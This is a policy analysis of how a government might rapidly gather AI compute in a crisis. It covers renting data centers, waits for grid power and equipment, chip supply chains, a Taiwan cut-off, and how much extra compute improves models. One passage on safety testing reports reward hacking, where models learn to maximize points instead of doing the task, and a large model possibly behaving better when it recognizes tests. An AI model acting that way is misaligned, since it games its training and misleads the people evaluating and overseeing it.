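In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its Memphis data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes SpaceX's stock offering filing, which gives the price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with capacity "ramping in May and June 2026". A site big enough for a frontier training run thus went from one developer to another in about two months, not counting negotiations.

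This is encouraging for the hedge, but the conditions were unusually good. SpaceX wanted to rent out the machines and was expanding elsewhere, and Anthropic already had software for Nvidia chips. A company that had to remove paying customers might take longer. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, which is a normal commercial term, but waiting that long would take up half of a six-month surge. If a government wanted machines sooner, its standby contracts would have to override the notice periods that owners promise their customers.

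### Why more copies are easier

Each copy of a finished model needs only a small group of chips and runs independently of the others. If a copy occupied 72 chips and handled 100 tasks at once, the 100,000 chips in the training example could run nearly 1,400 copies and about 139,000 tasks. It would make little difference whether the chips were in one building or 50. If one of the 50 buildings lost power, the others would keep working, whereas a fault in a training run can stop all the chips until engineers restart the run from the last saved point.

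Much of the preparation is also done. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already host models from Anthropic or OpenAI and sell access to them, so their engineers know how to run these models on their own chips. The model developers have limited control over some of those chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI may be unable to use the Microsoft hardware that runs its models for research, so officials who wanted that capacity would have to ask Microsoft.

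The newest chips are especially good at running AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A government that wanted to use agents to search the country's software for flaws should therefore care more about the age of the chips it takes over than about their number.

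A defensive surge still needs useful work for the AI copies to do. If thousands of copies find flaws in hospital software faster than people can check and repair them, more chips won't help.

### Who would lose service

The earlier proposal for standby contracts would have companies take chips from their own experiments first. That works for a deployment surge, because customers would not notice for a while. In a capability surge, the government wants more experiments, so the chips would have to come from customers.

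| Where the chips come from | Who would notice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers' experiments | Almost nobody at first | Later and perhaps weaker models |
| Recommendation and advertising systems | Users of social media, search and video | Advertising revenue |
| Free and low-priced AI services | Hundreds of millions of people | Slower answers, tighter usage limits |
| Large business customers | Companies that have built AI into their work | Broken contracts and halted work |

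Recommending content and advertisements (the second row) is probably the large use of compute that could be redirected with the least harm. Meta and Google use a great deal of compute for this, and people could put up with worse suggestions for a few months. The companies would object, since both credit AI for recent growth in their advertising income.

The earlier estimates set the cost of a takeover equal to the rent the machines would earn. For the 100,000-chip run, which needs less than one 100-megawatt site, that is at most $600 million over three months. SpaceX's deal with Anthropic implies a higher price, up to $1.25 billion for the same number of chips over the same period, though Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

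Rent understates an AI company's loss when the government takes machines that are serving customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its revenue in that period was about $16 billion, so each dollar of compute that served customers brought in more than $5. The government would owe much less compensation for taking a dollar's worth of research compute, at least in the short run.

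Sacra, an investment research site, reports that 74 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September came from 11,900 customers each paying at least $100,000 a year, and the rest came from about 40 million smaller customers. Cutting off the smaller customers to free computing power would protect most of the revenue, but it would anger far more people than cutting off the large ones.

Displaced customers would have trouble finding a substitute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the amount of text AI systems could process was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Prices for rented chips had risen about 30 percent by May. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that compute Anthropic bought at short notice that quarter cost "significantly more" than its long-term contracts and helped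 push it into an operating loss. A large takeover would raise prices for everyone still in the market. Some customers would probably switch to models they can run on their own machines, and many of the best of those are Chinese.

### How long it could last

New chips would gradually make up for the ones the government took. If the installed stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and all the new chips go to displaced users, those chips would replace a 10 percent diversion in about five weeks and a one-third diversion in a little over three and a half months. Customers would feel the shortage for longer, because their needs would also be growing.

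The large companies could survive a few months of lost sales. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover about eight quarters of operating expenses at the latest rate. But it also relies on sales to support its commitments to buy about $895 billion of goods and services, mostly compute and infrastructure. A company that expected repeated or open-ended takeovers would have reason to order less, and lenders would have reason to charge it more.

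A diversion of about 10 percent for 90 days therefore looks tolerable, and it fits the limit suggested for standby contracts. It is long enough for the training run in the worked example if preparation is finished before the takeover begins. If preparation starts on the day of the takeover, the chips would have to go back to their customers just as the run was ready to start.

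## How quickly power and chip supply can grow

Redirected chips must go back to their owners after a few months, so a longer effort depends on new data centers and new chips. In late 2026, a company starting from nothing waits about two years for an American data center, and often longer for a grid connection to run it. An AI chip takes most of a year to make and install, even when every factory has room for the order. The timing test's starting example allows 4 months for gathering resources, and no emergency powers can shorten either wait to that. Preparing before a crisis can shorten some of the waits, but the cost of doing so varies widely.

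Power and chips also limit each other. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year while chips' performance per watt grows 1.6-fold, AI's electricity use must rise by roughly 60 percent a year.

### The wait for electricity

The table lists recent wait times in the United States. A builder can pursue most of these items at the same time, so the longest wait usually sets the opening date.

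| What a builder needs | Typical wait | Slow cases |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection for a data center | 4 years | up to 7 years |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | 4.8 years | longer |
| Large transformer | about 2.5 years | 4–5 years |
| Large gas turbine | 2–3 years or more | 2031 for new orders |
| Smaller on-site generators | 1–2 years | longer |
| Data center, from approval to running chips | 2 years | about 3.6 years |

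Getting power to a data center usually takes longer than constructing the building. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, gives 18 to 24 months for the shell and, citing the property firm JLL, a national average of four years for the power. A utility has to study whether its lines and plants can carry the new load, then build whatever is missing. Many of the requests it studies are speculative, because developers ask several utilities to supply the same project.

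*Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a study for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, lists 41 ways to connect large customers to the grid sooner. One is a Texas law that makes anyone requesting 75 megawatts or more disclose similar requests elsewhere. Kahrl and Frick expect even the easier changes to take one to two years. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power lines, ordered six regional grid operators to address these delays and respond by August 17, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms*. FERC chose orders over a general rule, which would have taken longer and almost certainly met legal challenges, according to Latitude Media's *FERC to grid operators*.

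New power plants also have to queue for a grid connection. Those that began operating in the first half of 2026 had applied a median of 4.8 years earlier, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Advanced Energy United's *Generator Interconnection Progress Report* (2026) gives a similar figure of five years for 2025.

Waits for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, delay both kinds of connection. Power Magazine reports that waits in a 2025 survey averaged 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the type that links a power plant to the grid. Consultants at PwC put the longest waits for high-capacity units at four years, according to pv magazine (2026), while Phillips-Robins and colleagues put them at five. Manufacturers build each large transformer to order, and skilled workers are scarce.

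More factories might not be enough to prevent a shortage of grid equipment. Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, estimate that under high growth the United States will be about 28 percent short of transformers, inverters and similar equipment by 2030. In their model, copper runs short first, from 2027. For the same capacity, a data center's own transformers need about four times as much copper as ordinary ones. Manufacturers keep their production figures private, so Yao and Dvorkin use the supply of materials as a stand-in for factory capacity. Their model could therefore miss a shortage of trained workers.

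Gas turbines have the longest queue of all the equipment. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers, had 116 gigawatts under contract in the middle of 2026. It plans to produce 20 gigawatts a year from the third quarter of 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030 (GE Vernova, 2026). If output in 2029 is halfway between the 2028 and 2030 figures, the company would deliver 111 gigawatts by the end of 2030 and finish the existing orders in early 2031. Jaffe (2026) also reports that the company's deliveries now run to 2031.

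The queue for turbines is also getting longer. GE Vernova's *2Q 2026 Results & Outlook* (2026) shows that the company shipped 3 gigawatts in the second quarter and signed agreements for 20. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 gigawatts, and Mitsubishi had 35 gigawatts of its largest turbines on order.

Data centers themselves can be built quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, and GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's full range of build times as just over one year to about 3.6 years. According to Quartz (2026), xAI was aiming to bring its Colossus 2 site to a gigawatt in 12 months.

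Builders can't always repeat their fastest times. OpenAI's site in Abilene powered up its first phase in 13 months, the figure in the timing test. The contractor began the third and fourth buildings there in March 2025 and planned to finish them in a year, but they were still offline in June 2026, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026). A planner should count on something nearer the two-year median from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, which leaves out the time spent finding land and getting early permits.

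Local opposition can delay a project further or end it. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures that would restrict data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. A priority order for chips does not change local zoning. Military bases and national laboratories are mostly exempt from it, which is a good reason to prepare sites there.

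### Generating power on site

Data centers can open in two years despite four-year waits for a grid connection because many generate their own electricity. Companies install gas turbines or large engines beside the building and connect to the grid later. xAI's first Colossus site uses about 460 megawatts of turbines. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that such equipment takes one to two years to get and lets a site start operating at least a year sooner.

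On-site power costs more than grid power, but delay can cost even more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data center about $550 million over its life, while doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million. Utility Dive reported that GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, agreed in late 2025 that $2,500 per kilowatt fairly reflected American turbine prices. At that price, turbines for a 100-megawatt site cost $250 million.

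On-site power suits sites of a few hundred megawatts, but few contractors have run gigawatts this way. The turbines also pollute the surrounding area, which gives opponents another argument. A surge that began by buying small turbines would compete with the customers already buying them.

### Emergency orders

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run and utilities to link their systems during a war or an electricity emergency. A sudden increase in demand can count as an emergency, so an AI surge might qualify. If an order conflicts with environmental law, it lasts at most 90 days, but the secretary can renew it.

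Energy Secretary Chris Wright has used this authority freely. In May 2025 he ordered a large coal plant in Michigan to stay open days before its owner planned to close it, and he renewed the order repeatedly. During a winter storm in January 2026 he let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers.

These orders take effect within days, so they are one of the few energy measures fast enough for a surge. But they only affect existing equipment and can't shorten the wait for a new turbine. The Michigan plant can produce about 1,400 megawatts, enough for more than ten 100-megawatt data centers if the transmission lines between them have room. A government that has kept every old plant running in normal times has fewer left to call on in a crisis.

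### Data centers that step aside at peak hours

Utilities build enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and much of it is spare the rest of the time. A data center that agreed to cut its use during peak hours could connect without waiting for a new power plant.

According to the best-known estimate, from Duke University's *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), the existing grid could take 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25 percent of their annual electricity, and 126 gigawatts if they gave up 1 percent. The estimate covers areas with 95 percent of American demand, according to Facilities Dive. An industry alliance that includes Google and Nvidia now cites a figure of roughly 100 gigawatts.

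These figures give the total electricity that users must give up, but not how the cuts are spread over time. An annual cut of 0.25 percent could mean one complete shutdown of 22 hours or 175 hours at seven-eighths of normal power, and engineers would prepare for the two very differently.

Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, simulated the power system hour by hour in 16 regions, keeping power plants and batteries at 2024 levels and adding between 10 and 150 gigawatts of constant new demand. The model put the demand wherever the grid could best absorb it and cut it only when there was no other way to balance the system.

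| New demand (gigawatts) | Electricity given up | Average hours with cuts per year | Regions needing a cut of over 90% at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 0 | none |
| 25 | under 0.1% | 2 | 44% |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 16 | 88% |
| 75 | 0.2% | 62 | 88% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 146 | 94% |
| 150 | 1.5% | 459 | 94% |

At 50 gigawatts, no region needs cuts for more than 20 hours a year or for more than eight hours at a stretch, but most regions need nearly the whole load to be cut at least once. The only test at a working AI data center that Johnson and colleagues cite cut the load by 25 percent for three hours.

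They regard even these results as upper bounds. The model assumes that companies build where the grid has room, and they often don't. Under announced plans, the region that includes Virginia will have about 13 gigawatts of new data centers by 2030, while the model puts fewer than 4 there. With no new power plants, the data centers in that region would face power cuts in more than 550 hours a year. Electricity would also cost more, since grid operators would run older, more expensive plants more often. At 150 gigawatts, wholesale prices would be 28 percent higher than if utilities could build new plants.

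The estimate is still encouraging for a surge, which needs little power by national standards. The 90-day training run described earlier would need about 40,000 Blackwell chips, which fit in one 100-megawatt site. Even Berg and Ho's national project would draw 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 10 gigawatts that the modeled grid can absorb without any cuts. Getting power to a particular site is harder, and a flexible connection removes only part of the wait, because the site still needs lines and a transformer even if it does not need a new power plant.

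Being cut off from the grid for a few hours costs little. At $6.7 million a day, a 100-megawatt site that shut down completely for 20 hours a year would lose about $5.6 million, or 1 percent of the cost of opening a year late. Engineers can save a training run and restart it later, and backup generators could keep more urgent work going. Air-pollution rules limit how long these generators may run, but a section 202(c) order could relax the limits for those few hours.

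### Federal money for energy equipment

On April 20, 2026, President Trump signed five determinations under Title III of the Defense Production Act. They let the Energy Department support the grid, large energy projects, petroleum, coal and natural gas, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The grid determination describes the supply of transformers and substations as "dangerously limited", according to ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks*. ENR also reported that the department had not yet announced any projects, funding or dates.

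The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* identified three possible sources of funding under the Defense Production Act (DPA): whatever remained of the $1 billion Congress provided in 2025, the 2027 defense budget, and a separate spending bill. Congress had not passed either of the last two. The Energy Department also had $375 million for 2026 to strengthen the supply of transformers, but Congress hadn't appropriated it under the DPA, so the federation expected it to pay only for supporting work such as analysis.

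The October awards that drew attention went to oil refining and a gas pipeline. More gas may eventually help power plants, but neither award shortens the wait for a transformer. President Biden signed a similar determination on transformers in June 2022, and three years later the average wait was still about two and a half years. A determination authorizes officials to spend, but it has little effect until Congress provides the money.

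The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), an interim rule scheduled for publication on December 4, also lets the department place rated orders and allocate materials for energy projects. The department copied the procedures from the Energy Department's existing rules. The rule takes effect on publication, with 60 days for comments. To use the part of the law aimed at raising domestic energy supply, officials must find that the materials are scarce, critical and essential, and that the project can't reasonably go ahead without the order.

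The rule could help a gas field or a power plant on federal land get its equipment sooner. It might also leave two departments competing for the same transformers, each with a rated order. The rule's legal authority was due to expire on December 11, a week after publication, unless Congress renewed the DPA.

### From order to working chip

Nvidia designs chips but owns no factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does most of the work on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Taiwan, and it also makes Google's and Amazon's AI chips. The times below are approximate and assume that each factory starts immediately.

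| Stage | Main location | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Processing silicon wafers into processors | Taiwan | 3–5 months |
| Making high-bandwidth memory, alongside the processors | South Korea | 5–6 months |
| Packaging processors and memory together | Taiwan | 1–2 months |
| Testing and assembly into servers | Taiwan, Mexico, United States | 1–2 months |
| Installation in a finished data center | Where the chips will run | about 1 month |

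TSMC makes chips on disks of silicon called wafers, building up the circuits layer by layer in more than a thousand steps. Each layer must be finished before the next can start. Adding machines lets the factory process more wafers at once, but each wafer still takes months.

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory used with AI processors. With ordinary memory, a processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. High-bandwidth memory avoids much of this delay by stacking memory chips and connecting them with thousands of tiny vertical wires. The stacks take longer to make and test than the processors, so when nobody has memory in stock, its production limits how quickly chip supply can grow.

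TSMC then mounts two processors and eight memory stacks side by side on a thin base with very dense wiring. This packaging step was the main bottleneck when demand for AI chips rose sharply in 2023. By 2026, memory and the most advanced wafers were at least as scarce as packaging capacity. SK Hynix and Micron had sold all their high-bandwidth memory for 2026 before the year began.

The whole sequence takes about 8 to 11 months, but a new customer waits longer because other customers have reserved the coming months' production.

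### Why priority doesn't mean more chips

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nvidia receives 100,000 finished chips a month and has a year of orders waiting. The government places a rated order for 50,000. If Nvidia fills it from current production, the government has its chips in about two weeks and every other customer waits two weeks longer. At the end of the year, the factories have made 1.2 million chips, the same number as they would have made without the order.

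If the government instead orders 50,000 chips made from new wafers, it waits 8 to 11 months. Officials in a hurry should therefore take finished chips already promised to other buyers. The law also works best for finished chips, because an American rating doesn't bind the factory in Taiwan.

Chip factories offer rush service, in which selected wafers skip the waits between machines. This saves weeks on a small batch but slows the rest. Making more chips in total takes new production lines, and the machines for those lines have order backlogs.

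Power equipment works the same way, but diverting it can also limit the electricity supply. A rated order for a transformer takes it from the next buyer in line. If that buyer was a utility connecting a new power plant, the order would give one data center electricity sooner but leave the region with less.

### New chip factories

TSMC began building its most advanced factory of the time in Tainan, Taiwan, in January 2018 and reached volume production by the second quarter of 2020, which took a little over two years. In Arizona, it began construction in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, which took about three and a half years. TSMC blamed part of the delay on a shortage of workers who knew how to install the equipment. The Arizona factory started with an older generation of chips than TSMC was then making in Taiwan.

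TSMC may build its later American factories faster, since it has now trained workers and found suppliers there. Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, puts the company's planned American expansion at $165 billion. The expansion follows the CHIPS Act of 2022, a $59 billion federal program, with two-thirds of the money going to chip factories. Four years after that law, the United States still gets most of its AI chips from Taiwan. New factories are a matter of mobilization, since a factory begun on the day of a warning would open after almost any surge had succeeded or failed.

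The U.S. government has started to support other stages. In the summer of 2026 the Commerce Department announced $874 million in proposed awards, including up to $245 million for AI memory and up to $140 million for equipment that stacks and connects chips. Cytera welcomes the change because the money is aimed at bottlenecks. But the awards are for new technology, which companies will need years to bring into production.

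### If Taiwan stopped shipping

A blockade or war could stop Taiwan's exports overnight and, with them, most growth in computing power. Suppose 40 million H100-equivalents are running at the start of 2027 and the number would otherwise grow 2.6-fold to 104 million by the end of the year. If exports stopped at the start of the year, with two months' worth of chips already outside Taiwan, the total would stop growing at about 47 million.

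The Arizona factory would not fill the gap. TSMC has been sending AI chips made there back to Taiwan for packaging, and Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to start production at its Arizona plant only in early 2028. South Korea could keep making memory, but there would be few processors to attach it to. Samsung and Intel can make advanced processors outside Taiwan, but Nvidia would first have to redesign its chips for their factories, which usually takes more than a year.

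This is a bad case for a surge hedge because the cut-off would probably come with the kind of crisis that makes a surge attractive. The government could use only chips already in the country. Redirecting them would also hurt more, since the companies that gave them up couldn't buy replacements.

### The price of a shorter queue

The cheapest approach is to start early on the parts of a data center that take longest to build and put off buying the parts that become outdated quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is for computing equipment and $14 billion for everything else. The buildings, cooling and electrical systems account for most of the wait but only about a third of the cost.

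| Preparation | Wait it avoids | Rough cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-megawatt site with power but no chips | 2 years or more | $1.4 billion | Someone has to supply the chips |
| Turbines for a 100-megawatt site | 1–2 years | $250 million | Pollution, costly electricity |
| 20 spare transformers | about 2.5 years | $200 million | May not fit the site |
| Agreement to cut power at peak hours | Wait for new power plants | about $6 million a year per site | Work stops at short notice |
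| Purchase commitments for equipment | Part of the queue, years later | Little, if private demand holds | No use in the first months |
| Parts for 100,000 AI chips | about 5 months | under $500 million | Parts age, and packaging is in Taiwan |

Keeping a site with power but no chips ready would cost the government about $140 million a year, if it paid 5 percent interest on its $1.4 billion and wrote the building off over 20 years. Leaving a fully equipped site idle would forgo up to $2.4 billion. The site without chips would be most useful for secret work, because the intelligence agencies have already run short of suitable buildings.

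The building has to be fully fitted out in advance, though. Epoch AI's notes on construction speed describe a method for dating data centers that assumes 150 days between finishing the roof and first operation, for installing wiring, racks and networks. With a bare shell, most of that work would have to be done during the crisis.

Spare transformers look like the best bargain. The table assumes a price of $10 million each, an invented figure that is on the high side for most units. A single transformer that lets a 100-megawatt site open a year sooner could be worth $550 million to its operator. Transformers also last for decades, so a stockpile would stay useful much more like stored oil than like stored chips. But utilities use many different voltages and designs, so a government stockpile would have to consist of a few common types, and builders would have to plan their sites around them.

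Purchase commitments work more slowly. In late 2025 Strazik saw no reason to expand GE Vernova's turbine output beyond 20 gigawatts a year. By July 2026 the company was working toward 30, which it expects to reach only in 2030. Manufacturers wait for firm orders before they expand because earlier booms left them with empty factories. A government promise to buy turbines in the 2030s if private customers disappear would address that concern, and it would cost nothing if the customers stayed. If signed today, it would help in a crisis late in the decade.

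On the computing side, storing chip parts saves the most time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wafer costs $20,000 and yields 60 good processors. The 200,000 processors needed for 100,000 Blackwell chips would cost about $67 million, and memory at $4,000 a chip would add $400 million. If the finished chips sell for $35,000 each, or $3.5 billion in total, the parts cost less than a seventh of that. With both parts in storage, the government could have running chips in 3 to 5 months instead of 8 to 11, provided TSMC had the capacity to package them.

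Buying those parts today would take wafers and memory from companies that are already short of them, and the stock would fall further behind newer designs every year. It would also be useless in a blockade because the packaging lines are in Taiwan, so the government would need finished chips in the United States. It could pay Nvidia or a cloud company to store an extra 100,000 chips and ship the oldest to customers as new ones arrived, so that none was more than a few months old. At 5 percent interest, holding that stock would cost about $175 million a year, plus whatever value the chips lost in storage.

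## Whether more resources quickly produce better AI

Chips and electricity are worth gathering only if engineers can turn them into something useful in time. The starting example in the timing test used six months for that conversion. Running more copies of a finished model usually takes days or weeks. An experienced company can probably match a rival's model in three to seven months, though it needs know-how more than hardware. Extra chips help least with surpassing the best existing model, because much of the recent progress has come from better methods, which researchers have to develop partly in sequence.

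### What goes into a better model

Developers make a model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as math problems or programming jobs, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Both stages require compute, data, and people to design the algorithms. Better algorithms yield more capability from each unit of compute.

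Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 show how much the later stage can add. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, compared models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Three Claude Sonnet models released between June 2024 and February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279, according to a Chinese technology outlet's account of the data, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same loss as the older GPT-4o but scored 149 to GPT-4o's 127. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored only 137.

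A government that needs better AI quickly should start with the best model it already has and train it further with reinforcement learning, because this avoids the months of preparation that a large pretraining run needs. Much of the compute for reinforcement learning goes to running copies of the model on practice tasks, so scattered data centers can help.

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress became two to three times faster with reasoning models, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning. But the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and math. A fourth, which gives models only five tries at a problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A surge aimed at finding software flaws could bring quick gains, because a program can test whether an attack works.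 In a surge aimed at better intelligence analysis, models would have much less to practice on.

A government can pay for more experiments, but it can't easily hire more people who are good at choosing which ones to run. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes how a frontier lab screens ideas by cost and benefit and passes the selected ones to the people who plan the big training runs, so that they can reduce uncertainty before committing the compute.

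### Work that has to happen in order

The table shows how far spending can speed up each step.

| Step | What more chips or money can do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiments | Run hundreds at once | Each round needs the results of the one before |
| Tests at increasing scale | Very little | Months of successive runs |
| Final pretraining run | Shorten it, up to a point | Weeks of training, faults and restarts |
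| Reinforcement learning | Run more practice attempts at once | Writing tasks and repairing bad ones |
| Safety testing | Run more automated tests | People have to judge the results and fix problems |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three of the six conversion months go to work that has to happen in sequence. Doubling the chips might halve the other three months, for a total of four and a half. Ten times the chips would cut the total to 3.3 months, and no number of chips would cut it below three.

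Safety work is the easiest step to skip, because a developer can release a model before it finishes testing. Companies are currently spending more time on safety. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on November 30 that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and on making models behave as intended. In the timing test, six weeks is nearly a quarter of the conversion stage, and a president who had just declared an emergency would be under pressure to cancel the delay.

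The fastest route may also be one of the riskier ones. Kaplan warns that a small pretrained model with very heavy reinforcement learning may be less safe than a larger one. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and a flaw in how one of them awards points can teach a model to maximize points instead of doing the task. In the company's automated tests of four recent models, misbehavior scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. The largest model was also the best at recognizing tests, so it may simply have behaved better when it suspected it was being tested.

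### What drove the gains of 2026

Kaplan credits algorithms with most of the growth in capability over the past few years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations each. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier training example could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 33 days. Kaplan thinks a company that puts no limit on its research might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

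Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, but a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that the strongest ones may have used more. Benjamin Todd made a similar guess earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, because Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times as large. Other companies may also need more compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, believes his company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

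The claim also applies only to the training that produced each model, which uses less than half of companies' research and development compute. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Algorithms and compute are hard to separate because companies find better algorithms by running experiments on large numbers of chips.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that, across 13 OpenAI models, loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. Capability scores did not speed up to match, and researchers disagree about why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Planners therefore couldn't predict how much more a model would be able to do after a surge, even if they knew exactly how far the surge would lower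 its loss.

The chips for a final training run are easy to find. A run of 10^26 operations over 90 days needs about 37,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and would draw about 30 megawatts. But on Kaplan's account, a company that lacked the methods couldn't make up for them with a cluster of that size, which limits the value of a hedge built mostly on chips. Early warning also gets harder, because a rival could hide a 30-megawatt run much more easily than a gigawatt campus.

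### What extra chips would buy

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much capability comes from compute and how much from algorithms. They first put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, by assuming that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty. On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, similar to the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They then fitted the equation

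capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the payoff from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.3 a year, so a developer using the same amount of compute each year would still have gained a little over half of the 0.55 units.

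The two numbers also imply that the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to a factor of 50, mainly because k differed across the three Llama generations.

The equation also roughly estimates what a larger training run would gain from today's methods. The last column allows for evidence, discussed below, that one leading company now improves its models about twice as fast.

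| Increase in training compute | Units of capability gained | Months of progress at 0.55 units a year | Months at twice that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.12 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 3.5 times | 0.21 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 times | 0.39 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| 100 times | 0.77 | 16.9 | 8.4 |

The five largest American developers together had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. If a government could put all of it into one run, the resulting model would be less than five months ahead of the one OpenAI could have trained alone. A tenfold increase in compute would give a lead of 6 to 10 months, depending on which Llama generation the estimate is based on. These estimates include only the gains from scale and exclude the preparation time that a much larger run needs.

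Officials could put the extra chips into experiments instead. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If compute grows 3.5-fold and the number of researchers stays the same, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 3.5^0.45, or about 1.8. Over six months, that would add roughly 0.11 units of capability, equal to another two and a half months of progress. Even if the same chips could do both jobs at once, pooling would add only about seven months of progress in total.

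The formula probably oversimplifies the choice between experiments and large training runs. Some methods help only in very large runs, so researchers can't find them with small tests. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique improves efficiency by 10 percent in a tiny run and fourfold in a large one. Davidson doubts that this effect seriously slows AI-driven research, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. It could matter more in a surge, because engineers would suddenly be training at a scale where nobody had tested their methods.

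Pooling may also add less compute in the future. According to Epoch AI, the leading developers' share of the world's AI compute may grow much larger within a few years, which would leave fewer chips outside those companies for a government to redirect.

### Companies that started late

Four companies with very different resources have tried to catch up with the frontier in recent years. Their records are the closest thing to an experiment on whether money and chips can quickly produce better AI.

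| Developer | Start | Resources | First strong model | Gap behind the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | July 2023 | First 100,000 chips installed in about four months; about 4 × 10^26 operations for Grok 3 | Grok 3, after 19 months | About 3 months in mid-2025 |
| DeepSeek | Mid-2023 | 2,048 chips for the final run of its V3 model | R1, after about 18 months | About 4 months in January 2025 |
| Moonshot | Early 2023 | Far fewer chips than the American companies | Kimi K2, after about 28 months | About 3 months in December 2026 |
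| Meta's rebuilt group | Mid-2025 | About 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 | Muse Wonder, after about 15 months | Large in November 2026 |

xAI, Elon Musk's company, is the best case for spending. It started with no models, hired experienced researchers and built one of the largest training sites in the world. By the summer of 2025 its Grok 4 was level with OpenAI's o3 on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, and 0.14 units below GPT-5, which is about three months of progress. Still, the company needed 19 months to produce a strong model, three times the conversion period in the timing test. In 2026 its successor rented the whole of that first site to Anthropic, so a shortage of chips was probably not its main problem.

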